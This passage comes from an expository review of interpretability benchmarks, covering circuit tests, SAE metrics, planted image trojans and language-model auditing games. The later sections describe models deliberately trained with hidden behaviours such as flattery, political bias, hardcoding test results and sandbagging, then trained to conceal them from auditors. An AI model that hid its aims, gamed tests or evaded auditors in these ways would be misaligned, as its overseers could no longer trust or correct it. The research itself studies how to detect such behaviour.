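The low scores for the carry are harder to interpret. Gemma's were no better than chance, and Llama's were only slightly encouraging. Mueller and colleagues say that the models may store the carry in a form these methods can't pick out, or may not represent it at all. In the second case, even the best possible method would score badly, for the same reason that nobody could recover the formula in Casper's transformer challenge. Unlike misclassifying an ImageNet photograph, failing to find the carry is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

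IIA also tests one variable without checking the rest of the algorithm. Causal scrubbing, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used on Casper's digit network, is stricter. If a component stores only the carry, replacing its value on 17+25 with its value on 18+36, which also has a carry of 1, should leave the model's output at 42. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps throughout the explanation at once. The full version treats every path from input to output separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the test impractical. If a signal could either pass through or skip each layer, 12 layers would give 4,096 paths and 24 layers nearly 17 million.

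### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used the benchmark for an open competition in 2025. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that four teams entered ten methods. Three teams competed in the circuit track and one in the variable track. The ImageNet challenge, by comparison, attracted 21 teams in its first three years.

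In the circuit track, Mondorf and colleagues combined the scores of several existing methods. Nikankin and colleagues recalculated each connection's score on different samples of the training data and discarded connections that seemed helpful in some samples and harmful in others. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths through the model instead of single connections.

No entry improved the best CMD for any combination of model and task by more than 0.01, although Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable. There was little room to improve, since the benchmark's own baselines had already scored 0.00 and 0.01 on arithmetic and on names with Llama. Scores were clustered near zero error from the start, as MNIST's were after years of use. The science questions with Llama left more room, with best scores of 0.11 and 0.18, but no team submitted circuits for them.

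The CPR scores rose more. The best score for names rose from 1.63 to 1.88 with Qwen and from 2.30 to 2.43 with GPT-2. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score about 1, so these circuits favour the right answer roughly twice as strongly as the model does. The higher-scoring circuits are better at isolating helpful components but further from the model's actual behaviour.

Results also varied a lot between models. Brunello and colleagues' method had a CMD of 0.02 for names with GPT-2 and 0.57 with Qwen. The teams covered different numbers of the 11 combinations, perhaps because some lacked the computing power for the larger models. The two most successful teams covered three and nine. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner, since the best method depends on the metric. They left the leaderboard open for further entries.

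The gains in the variable track were larger. Hirlimann and colleagues added non-linear steps to DAS, which let it combine neurons in more complicated ways than a weighted sum. For Llama, IIA rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. IIA for the carry did not improve.

### A circuit's score depends on how the rest is ablated

Miller and colleagues tested a well-known circuit for the name task in GPT-2. Wang and colleagues, who found the circuit, had reported that it recovers 87% of the model's logit gap. They had ablated the components outside the circuit by replacing their values with averages, and only at certain positions in the sentence. Miller and colleagues changed these details one at a time. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score, in one case to well over 100%. The score fell when they used values from another sentence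 instead of averages, and when they ablated at every position instead of only certain ones. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero, which would have made the circuit look worthless.

The score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit gap is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 2. If we average the gaps first, the circuit recovers $2.5/2.5=100\%$ of the model's gap. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found individual sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of per cent, so a circuit can match the model on average and still fail on many sentences.

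Even when the mechanism is known, the correct circuit can depend on the kind of ablation. The compiled Tracr network that calculates the share of x's has a connection from the input to the attention head, which the head uses to work out which positions come earlier. The connection carries the same position information whatever the letters are, so replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, and the connection seems not to belong in the circuit. Setting its value to zero removes this information, which makes the connection seem essential. Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic methods that ablate with values from other inputs, but scored them against the circuit that matters under zero ablation, so all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the circuit for ablation with values from other inputs, all three were perfect.

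Mueller and colleagues use the same ablation to evaluate everyone. This makes the comparison fair and resembles the ImageNet organisers' choice of a single error measure. But the ImageNet organisers had found that their candidate measures ranked the entries in the same order, whereas the circuit required can depend on the ablation. Miller and colleagues recommend choosing the ablation to fit the research question. For example, zeros would suit a study of how GPT-2 decides to output a name at all, while averages would suit a study of how it chooses between two names. The leaderboard covers the second type of question, and its ranking may not hold for the first.

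### Many circuits for one behaviour

A benchmark that rewards finding "the" circuit seems to assume that there is only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They also found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit to interpret its units as logic gates, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total.

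Starting from an algorithm didn't help. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler gates, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted with an IIA of 100%, with each algorithm fitting in at least one place. These explanations disagree about which steps the network carries out or where, so they can't all be right in the ordinary sense.

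The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number, presumably because it left less spare capacity. Choosing the smallest circuit still did not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

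They discuss several replies to their own result. The networks are tiny and the tasks artificial, so the problem might fade in a language model, although they think anyone who expects this should show why. Physicists use equivalent theories that describe different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a model can accept any explanation that lets them do so.

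That last reply suits the leaderboard fairly well. Two different circuits with the same CMD would tie, and the benchmark would still separate both from a random one. But it cannot support the claim that the top entry has found how the model works. ImageNet never had this difficulty because it scored only the answers, so two classifiers that correctly answered "whippet" were both right even if they reached that answer differently.

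### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The non-linear methods that did best in the variable track face a more basic objection. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping between a network and an algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input, that some setting of each layer can produce each output, and that the network is large enough to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.

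The sum 17+25 shows roughly how such a mapping can pass the test by doing the addition itself, even if the model has no carry. If the model's internal values identify the whole input, the mapping can use them to determine that the sum is 17+25. When the carry in the algorithm is changed from 1 to 0, the algorithm's answer becomes 32, and the mapping returns whatever internal values make the model output 32.

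Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible mappings on real networks, using the name task and Pythia, a family of language models for which every stage of training is public. The mappings reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible mapping was near perfect at every stage. Linear mappings, which can only rotate the internal values, came close to perfect only once the model had finished training.

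Flexible mappings also hid differences between layers. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear mappings found the intermediate comparisons well in the early layers but much less well in the third. Flexible mappings found them almost perfectly in all three, so the result no longer showed where the network stored them.

Sutter and colleagues caution that the proof shows a perfect mapping exists, but relies on an extreme form of overfitting. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. For one algorithm they tried, even the flexible mapping stayed at about 50%. A hidden test set should therefore catch some bad mappings, but it will not catch all of them, because the mappings that scored 100% did so on held-out inputs too.

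Restricting competitors to linear mappings would close the loophole, but it would also assume that models store information linearly. Some evidence suggests that they don't always, and the missing carry may be an example. Arad and colleagues acknowledge the problem and ask for more checks that the winning features belong to the model. Hirlimann and colleagues' simpler version, which had much less freedom, scored about as well as their more flexible one, which is somewhat reassuring. A more direct check would be to train the same mapping on a copy of the model with random weights, as Adebayo and colleagues did for saliency maps, and count only the difference between the two scores. Judging by the Pythia results, the most flexible mapping would then score almost nothing on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, while a linear one would keep much of its score.

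## Scoring learned features and their descriptions

Outside tests like Mueller and colleagues', people usually train an SAE to find features that nobody has named, so they have no list of right answers. They also have to score both the dictionary, which may contain tens of thousands of features, and the phrase that describes each feature, such as "deadlines". The two need separate scores, since a sensible feature can get a bad description and a feature the model doesn't use can get an accurate one.

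### Predicting activity from a description

Researchers usually have a language model write the descriptions, because there are too many to write by hand. In 2023 Bills and colleagues introduced simulation scoring to check descriptions of single neurons. One model reads passages in which a neuron is active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict the neuron's activity on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activity. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, note that simulation scoring takes a lot of computation.

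Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection, a judge model reads the description and some passages, and picks out the passages that activate the feature. Here is an invented example with two rival descriptions of one feature:

| Passage | Feature active? | Prediction from "deadlines" | Prediction from "Friday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form is due on Friday. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
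| Entries close at midnight. | Yes | Yes | No |
| You have two weeks to appeal. | Yes | No | No |
| The bridge opened in 1932. | No | No | No |
| He peeled the potatoes. | No | No | No |
| She missed her bus on Friday. | No | No | Yes |

"Deadlines" gives the right answer for five of the six passages (83%), while "Friday" does so for three, which is no better than guessing. The feature is the same in both columns, so a low score may mean only that the description is bad. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* proposes scoring features without writing descriptions, to avoid mixing the quality of the feature with the quality of its description.

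The other test, fuzzing, also checks where in the passage the feature is active. The judge might see the first passage twice, once with "due" marked and once with "form" marked, and have to decide which marking fits the description.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical set-up for detection in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They sampled 200 features from each SAE and had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most. For each feature, the judge then classified 50 passages that activated it at various strengths and 50 random passages that did not.

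This half-and-half mix inflates the scores of descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and its description leads the judge to pick every active passage and 4% of the rest. The judge gets 98 of the 100 test passages right, but in ordinary text it would pick about 40 wrong passages for every right one.

A description based on the strongest examples may also fit only those examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) checked for this by recomputing its scores on randomly selected fragments of text. Even a perfect score on such fragments shows only that the description predicts when the feature is active, not whether the feature affects the model's output. Critics raised the same problem with Bau and colleagues' labels for image units.

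### An automatic score for units in vision models

Researchers often explain a unit in an image classifier by showing the pictures that activate it most and least. Borowski and colleagues turned this into an experiment. Participants see a set of strongly activating pictures and a set of weakly activating ones, then judge which of two new pictures activates the unit more. They do well if the unit responds to something they can recognise.

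Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participant with a program. It uses DreamSim, a measure of picture similarity tuned to match human judgments. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating sets, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the new pictures, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity of a picture to a set. The probability of a right answer is

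$$p=\sigma\Big(\alpha\big[(s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-))-(s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-))\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ sets how confident the program is. Suppose $q^+$ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong set and 0.3 to the weak one, while $q^-$ has 0.35 and 0.4. The bracket is then $0.3-(-0.05)=0.35$. Because this is positive, $p$ is above one half. The Machine Interpretability Score averages $p$ over 20 such tasks for each unit.

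Zimmermann and colleagues first compared the score with existing human answers for 767 units from nine models, with about 30 people per unit. The correlation was 0.80 for single units, and they estimated that noise in the human answers would limit the correlation to about 0.82 even for a perfect score. They had set $\alpha$, the only adjustable number, using 5% of those units.

Before collecting any new answers, they then predicted which units people would do best and worst on. In each of two networks, they picked the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and recruited 236 people on Mechanical Turk. People did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. Few interpretability metrics have passed a test this direct. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted this kind of check before anyone used a score in place of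 tests with people.

The program made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 models, which Zimmermann and colleagues estimate would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. Models that classified pictures more accurately tended to have less interpretable units. The score measures only whether the pictures that activate a unit most look different to people from those that activate it least. It does not cover pictures that activate the unit moderately, or the unit's effect on the classification. Zimmermann and colleagues hope that developers will train networks to score well, but a network could perhaps do so just by making the pictures at those two extremes easier to tell apart.

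### SAEBench

In symbols, an SAE turns a model's internal values $x$ into a longer list $h$, with one number per feature, and rebuilds them as $\hat{x}$:

$$h=\text{ReLU}(W_Ex+b_E),\qquad \hat{x}=W_Dh+b_D.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that the list is longer because a model may store more features than it has internal values at that point. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt values, and the second penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero.

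For years researchers judged new SAE designs mainly by how well they rebuilt the values for a given number of active features. One way to express this is the loss recovered. If $H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's prediction error, $H^*$ its error when it runs on the rebuilt values and $H_0$ its error with those values set to zero, the score is

$$\frac{H^*-H_0}{H_{\text{orig}}-H_0}.$$

With errors of 3, 3.5 and 8, the score is $4.5/5=0.9$.

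*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) shows why a high score is not enough. An SAE with unlimited features could reserve one for every possible input and reconstruct each input perfectly with a single active feature, but it would explain nothing. A more realistic fault is feature absorption. If one feature responds to "pig", a separate "mammal" feature can stay inactive on pigs, which reduces the number of active features. The "mammal" feature then responds only to mammals other than pigs, so a reader who trusts its description will be wrong about pigs.

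Their benchmark therefore uses eight metrics:

| Metric | What the test does | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Runs the model on the rebuilt values | Predictions barely change |
| Description score | Runs the detection test | The judge is usually right |
| Sparse probing | Classifies a concept, such as sentiment, from one or a few features | High accuracy |
| Absorption | Looks for gaps in features for a word's first letter | Few gaps |
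| RAVEL | Copies selected features from "Tokyo" into "Paris" | The model puts Paris in Japan but keeps its language French |
| Unlearning | Suppresses features linked to biology | Only biology answers get worse |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Removes gender features from a biased classifier of professions | The classifier gets professions right more often |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Removes the features for one class | Only that class's classifier gets worse |

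Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that better reconstruction did not reliably bring better results on other metrics. The clearest case is the Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size. It was slightly worse than its rivals on the traditional measures but did best on five of the eight metrics at typical levels of sparsity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Gated SAEs reconstructed the values better than the earlier design, but people who judged the features without knowing which SAE they came from found them about equally interpretable.

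### An audit of the benchmark

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), one of SAEBench's makers, audited six of the benchmark's metrics, including one added after publication. He first scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, so any difference between the scores was noise. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores, the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, must differ by about $3.93s$ before we can be 95% confident that the SAEs really differ. For the newer version of sparse probing, which uses 113 datasets instead of five, this threshold was 0.008 or less. For one version of TPP it was 0.083, nearly as large as the SAE's score of 0.094.

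Chanin also tested SAEs on artificial data made from 16,384 known features. SAEs that recovered the true features better scored higher on sparse probing, but the scores could saturate. On one task almost every trained SAE scored above 99%, although their features matched the true ones with an average similarity of only 0.56 to 0.79. SCR gave a perfect dictionary, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On a real language model, SCR and TPP scores even fell during training when the test removed 500 features. Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP.

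His last test compared four variants of the Matryoshka SAE, each trained three times. Researchers often make small comparisons like this. Only seven of 34 scores could distinguish differences between the variants from random variation, and four of the seven measured reconstruction. The most precise scores are therefore the ones that Karvonen and colleagues had warned against relying on. Rankings of very different SAEs were broadly similar across metrics, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but for the similar variants the correlation was only 0.08. If a developer trains each variant once and picks the one that scores best, the choice mostly reflects random variation between training runs.

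### Steering and simple rivals

A dictionary could also be judged by how useful it is, for instance in steering, where someone changes a model's internal values to push its output towards a concept. Wu and colleagues compared steering methods in AxBench, a 2025 benchmark. According to Chanin's summary, SAEs did worse than asking for the concept in the prompt, and worse than difference-in-means. Difference-in-means averages the internal values over texts with the concept, subtracts the average over texts without it, and shifts the model's internal values in the direction of the difference.

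*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports a similar comparison in an astronomy network. All 15 SAEs it tested steered the network better than a random direction did, so their features carried information. But 13 of the 15 steered it less well than difference-in-means, and reconstruction quality did not predict which ones would do well. Changing only the random seed changed an SAE's result by up to 18.4 percentage points.

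Some researchers defend SAEs as steering tools. *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a direct reply to AxBench, *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. *CE-Bench* (2025), another SAE benchmark, cites work by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov whose title states that SAEs are good for steering "if you select the right features". If so, a poor result may come from the choice of feature rather than the dictionary, although users also have to make that choice.

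A feature's description can still be true when a prompt outperforms the feature, since a prompt changes the output without explaining anything. Difference-in-means also needs examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. But the comparisons do undermine the inference that high benchmark scores mean practical value. Chanin also cites classifiers built on SAE features that did worse than plain logistic regression, and a Google DeepMind team's negative results on a safety task.

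### Features from an untrained network

Heap and colleagues applied Adebayo and colleagues' random-weights test to description scores. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights, then sampled 100 features from each SAE for the fuzzing test. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more in the smallest models.

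A random network can produce features that are easy to describe because it treats the same word consistently. Every "Friday" enters the network as the same list of numbers, so an SAE can learn a feature for it, and the description "the word Friday" is correct. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a word a new list of random numbers, and the scores fell almost to chance.

They also measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share that falls on token $t$ in the feature's strongest examples, the entropy is

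$$-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that responds only to "due" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to "due", "deadline", "expires" and "overdue" has an entropy of 2. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, as it should if features become more abstract, but did not rise this way in the random models. The description scores did not show this difference. However, entropy can't replace them, because the control with fresh random numbers had high entropy throughout.

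Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average description score is weak evidence of learned computation, not that SAEs fail on trained models. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, two of SAEBench's makers, accepted the results but thought the scoring procedure partly explained them. Their reply is a better defense of SAEs than of the scores, since other researchers use much the same procedure.

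### Random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the SAE instead. In one baseline, the directions that features use to rebuild the values ($W_D$) stay random throughout training, and in another, the weights that decide when each feature is active ($W_E$) do. A third, "soft-frozen" baseline lets each direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs. Explained variance measures how well the SAE rebuilds the values, and 1 is perfect.

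| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random activity weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also scored 0.88 for descriptions, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Across all comparisons, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 on explained variance, 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, so Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. With random activity weights, only about 30% of features had description scores above 0.7.

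The soft-frozen baseline, which did best, is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, so it can learn a good part of a real feature. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which lowers that maximum to about 0.31, the RAVEL score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This result is better evidence than the one at 0.8 for their main point, that scores on these metrics depend on a lot besides learned directions.

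Their artificial data also show that a design can reconstruct much of its input while recovering few of the true features. They mixed 3,200 known features into lists of 100 numbers. When all the features were equally common, one popular design explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three features. Another design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, but it lost most of that advantage when some features were much rarer than others. On a real language model, partly random versions of TopK again came close to the trained version.

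A metric passes this kind of test only if it scores the trained SAE above its random counterpart by more than the noise. For ordinary sparse probing with one feature, Chanin's threshold was 0.035. The table shows a gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the one with random directions, so a single run of each could not establish a real difference. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three baselines on the same data, repeat this with several seeds where possible, and report the gap for each metric separately. They describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

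Even a large gap over a random dictionary would not show that the SAE had found the model's own features. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur when the same SAE is retrained from a different seed, yet both versions could beat a random dictionary.

Some tests do separate learned features from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs recovered much more of the state of a chess game from a trained network than from a random one. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used SAE features to match corresponding items, such as statements in formal mathematics. Its criterion, fixed in advance, was that the SAE had to beat a random dictionary of the same width and sparsity on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. The SAE won 16 of the 17 comparisons eventually run and tied the other. Both tests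 check results against answers that do not depend on the SAE, rather than judging whether a feature's description sounds right.

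## Tests that hide a behaviour for the method to find

The makers of the wolf and husky classifier knew that it relied on snow because they had trained it to. Later researchers have turned this approach into a kind of benchmark. The tester trains a model to have a particular fault or habit, then gives the model to someone who hasn't been told what the fault or habit is. A method scores well if its user finds the planted behaviour. The answer key takes almost no work to write, even for a network with billions of weights, because the tester chose the behaviour. Unlike the key to a compiled network, it doesn't explain how the model produces that behaviour.

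### Hidden triggers in an image classifier

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs. A trojan is a fault in which some trigger in the picture makes the network output a particular wrong label. To plant them, they continued the network's training with a small share of altered examples, which lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2.9 percentage points. There are four trojans of each of three kinds:

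| Trigger | Example | Wrong label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch pasted into the picture | Smiley emoji | Bullfrog | 95.8% |
| The style of the whole picture | Elephant skin | Ice cream | 100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in the picture | Fork | Cicada | 30.8% |

Some triggers work on only one kind of picture. For example, a green star makes the network label a wallet "orangutan", but the network should ignore the star in pictures of other things. Ordinary test pictures don't reveal such faults unless they contain the trigger.

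Casper and colleagues tested 16 attribution methods on pictures that already contained a patch, which made the test easier. They measured the correlation between each saliency map and the true position of the patch in 100 pictures, with a simple edge detector as a baseline. Only occlusion, the sliding-window method described earlier, consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods did modestly better than it on average. *What Do You See?*, a 2020 forerunner, evaluated seven attribution methods on 36 ImageNet classifiers with planted triggers.

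The position of a patch is a better answer key than a region drawn by a person, but a faithful map can still lose points. This happens if the network responds only to the yellow of the smiley and the map marks only the yellow parts. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion is known to work poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features, so its success with patches may not extend to other faults.

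An engineer looking for an unknown fault usually has no picture that triggers it, so Casper and colleagues also tested nine feature-synthesis methods, most of which generate new images that push the network towards a chosen label. For each trojan, people saw ten images from one method and picked the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people judged each method, and another group saw images from all nine. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and people were right no more than 50% of the time with any single method. Those who saw the combined images did slightly better than those who saw images from any one method, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method generally succeeded in revealing the style triggers.

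Casper and his collaborators developed all three of the best methods, much as RISE had done best on the metrics its own inventors proposed. Scoring was also slow because it needed 1,000 participants. Casper and colleagues tried replacing them with CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, but people gave better and more consistent answers.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest on the same network. People using the best earlier method had found the trigger 49% of the time, and one challenge was to beat that result. Yun's team set a new record by training an image generator to produce patches that fool the network.

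The other challenge concerned four trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. All four were everyday objects, and competitors could use any means to identify them. The ticks mark correct guesses:

| Entry | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Nicolson | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | Christmas tree |
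| Moore and colleagues | ✓ | Basket | ✓ | ✓ |
| Nguyen | ✓ | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

This is impressive, since the triggers worked only 18–40% of the time and there was no list of options. But both entries that found all four compared the faulty network with an ordinary ImageNet classifier. Nicolson's method, for instance, takes a list of words, measures how sensitive each network is to each concept, and picks those that affect the faulty network much more. The comparison works because the organisers added the faults to a normal network. If a fault came from the ImageNet photographs, the ordinary classifier would probably have it too, and the comparison would miss it.

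### Auditing games with language models

Researchers call this kind of test an auditing game when it uses a language model. In early versions, teams of people investigated a model without knowing what its makers had planted in it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a hidden aim. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, questioning alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. These games need skilled people, who can't play the same game again once they know the answer.

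AuditBench replaces the people with an investigator agent, a language model that can use tools. The benchmark consists of 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, four for each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from the company Anthropic. In each set of four, two models learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to reveal it under questioning, using a weaker method for one model in each pair and a stronger method for the other.

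The agent can chat with the model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also has an extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each tool.

Some of the tools are black-box, meaning they use only the model's inputs and outputs. The agent might write the opening words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue a plain text outside any conversation. White-box tools use the model's internal values. They include SAE features, steering, the logit lens and the activation oracle. The logit lens converts values from a middle layer into the words they would produce if they came from the last layer. The activation oracle is a language model trained to describe internal values in plain language.

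| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, many generated prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, many generated prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing a given opening, many generated prompts | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automatic auditor, Petri | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

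The three leading tools use a second language model to write a varied set of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three tools scored 34.5–35.0%, slightly below ordinary chat. SAE features and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

Success also depended heavily on how the models were trained. Averaged over all tools, it was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger kind. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the first group, but lowered it by almost four points on models with the stronger concealment. Text continuation reached 86.6% on the first group, probably in part because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to produce similar documents. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.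 A benchmark with only one type of training could therefore have suggested either that white-box tools help or that they hurt, depending on the type.

### Evidence the agent does not use

An agent's success rate measures the tool and the agent together. Sheshadri and colleagues found several cases where a tool produced the right evidence but the agent still failed. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. SAE features from this model pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The agent also never tried plain text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

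A tool that helps the agent find one behaviour can also distract it from another. With Petri's transcripts, the agent identified models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But for models that withhold information to protect animals, its successes fell from 60 with chat alone to 37 with the transcripts, because it relied on them and explored less for itself.

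The clearest success for SAEs was on a model that argues against AI regulation. The agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with SAE features. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and two of the black-box tools each led to 15 successes. This model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used while developing the tools, so it is not an entirely independent test.

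Black-box tools had also done best in an earlier comparison. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. White-box tools helped an auditor guess the fact, but it worked better to have the model continue a reply that had begun to reveal it. This should not be surprising, because these tests hide a behaviour that shows in the model's outputs, so white-box tools are up against well-chosen questions that can also reveal it.

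### The elicitation confound

A test that leaves out that competition can easily mislead. Suppose an agent using an interpretability tool finds the planted behaviour in 80% of models. If it would also have found the behaviour in 80% by asking each model to explain itself, the tool added nothing. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder, and they built a benchmark to remove it.

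Pando has 720 versions of a small language model, Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters. Each uses its own hidden rule to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a car. Every case has ten fields, such as colour, year and horsepower, and the rule uses between one and four of them. An agent sees a model's answers to ten random cases, then has to predict its answers to 90 others.

Here is an invented rule with two fields. If the car is red, buy it if it has more than 150 horsepower. If it is blue, buy it if it has 150 or less. Suppose the agent has seen four answers:

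| Colour | Horsepower | Year | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 200 | 2019 | Yes |
| Blue | 120 | 2021 | Yes |
| Red | 110 | 2012 | No |
| Blue | 210 | 2010 | No |

The rule "Buy any car from 2015 or later" also fits all four answers. A red car from 2011 with 180 horsepower would distinguish the two rules, because the true rule gives yes and the rule about years gives no. Six more answers would probably rule out the wrong rule, but longer rules allow many more candidates. If every field has two values, there are 120 ways to choose three fields and 70 ways to assign yes to half of their eight combinations, which makes 8,400 candidate rules. A wrong rule that matches each answer with probability one half fits all ten with probability $1/1{,}024$, so about eight wrong rules would fit by luck.

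The agent could also ask the model for its reasons, and Zhong and colleagues control how the model responds. They trained a third of the models to give the true reason after each answer (in our example, the colour and the horsepower), a third to give a false reason based on fields the rule never uses, such as the year, and the rest to answer only yes or no. The agent can get the rule from a truthful model by asking. For the other models, a tool that identifies which fields affect the answer could help by showing that changing the year makes no difference.

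Zhong and colleagues also put a limit on how much a tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten observed answers, $V$ the model's stated reason, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^{*}$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the given information, then

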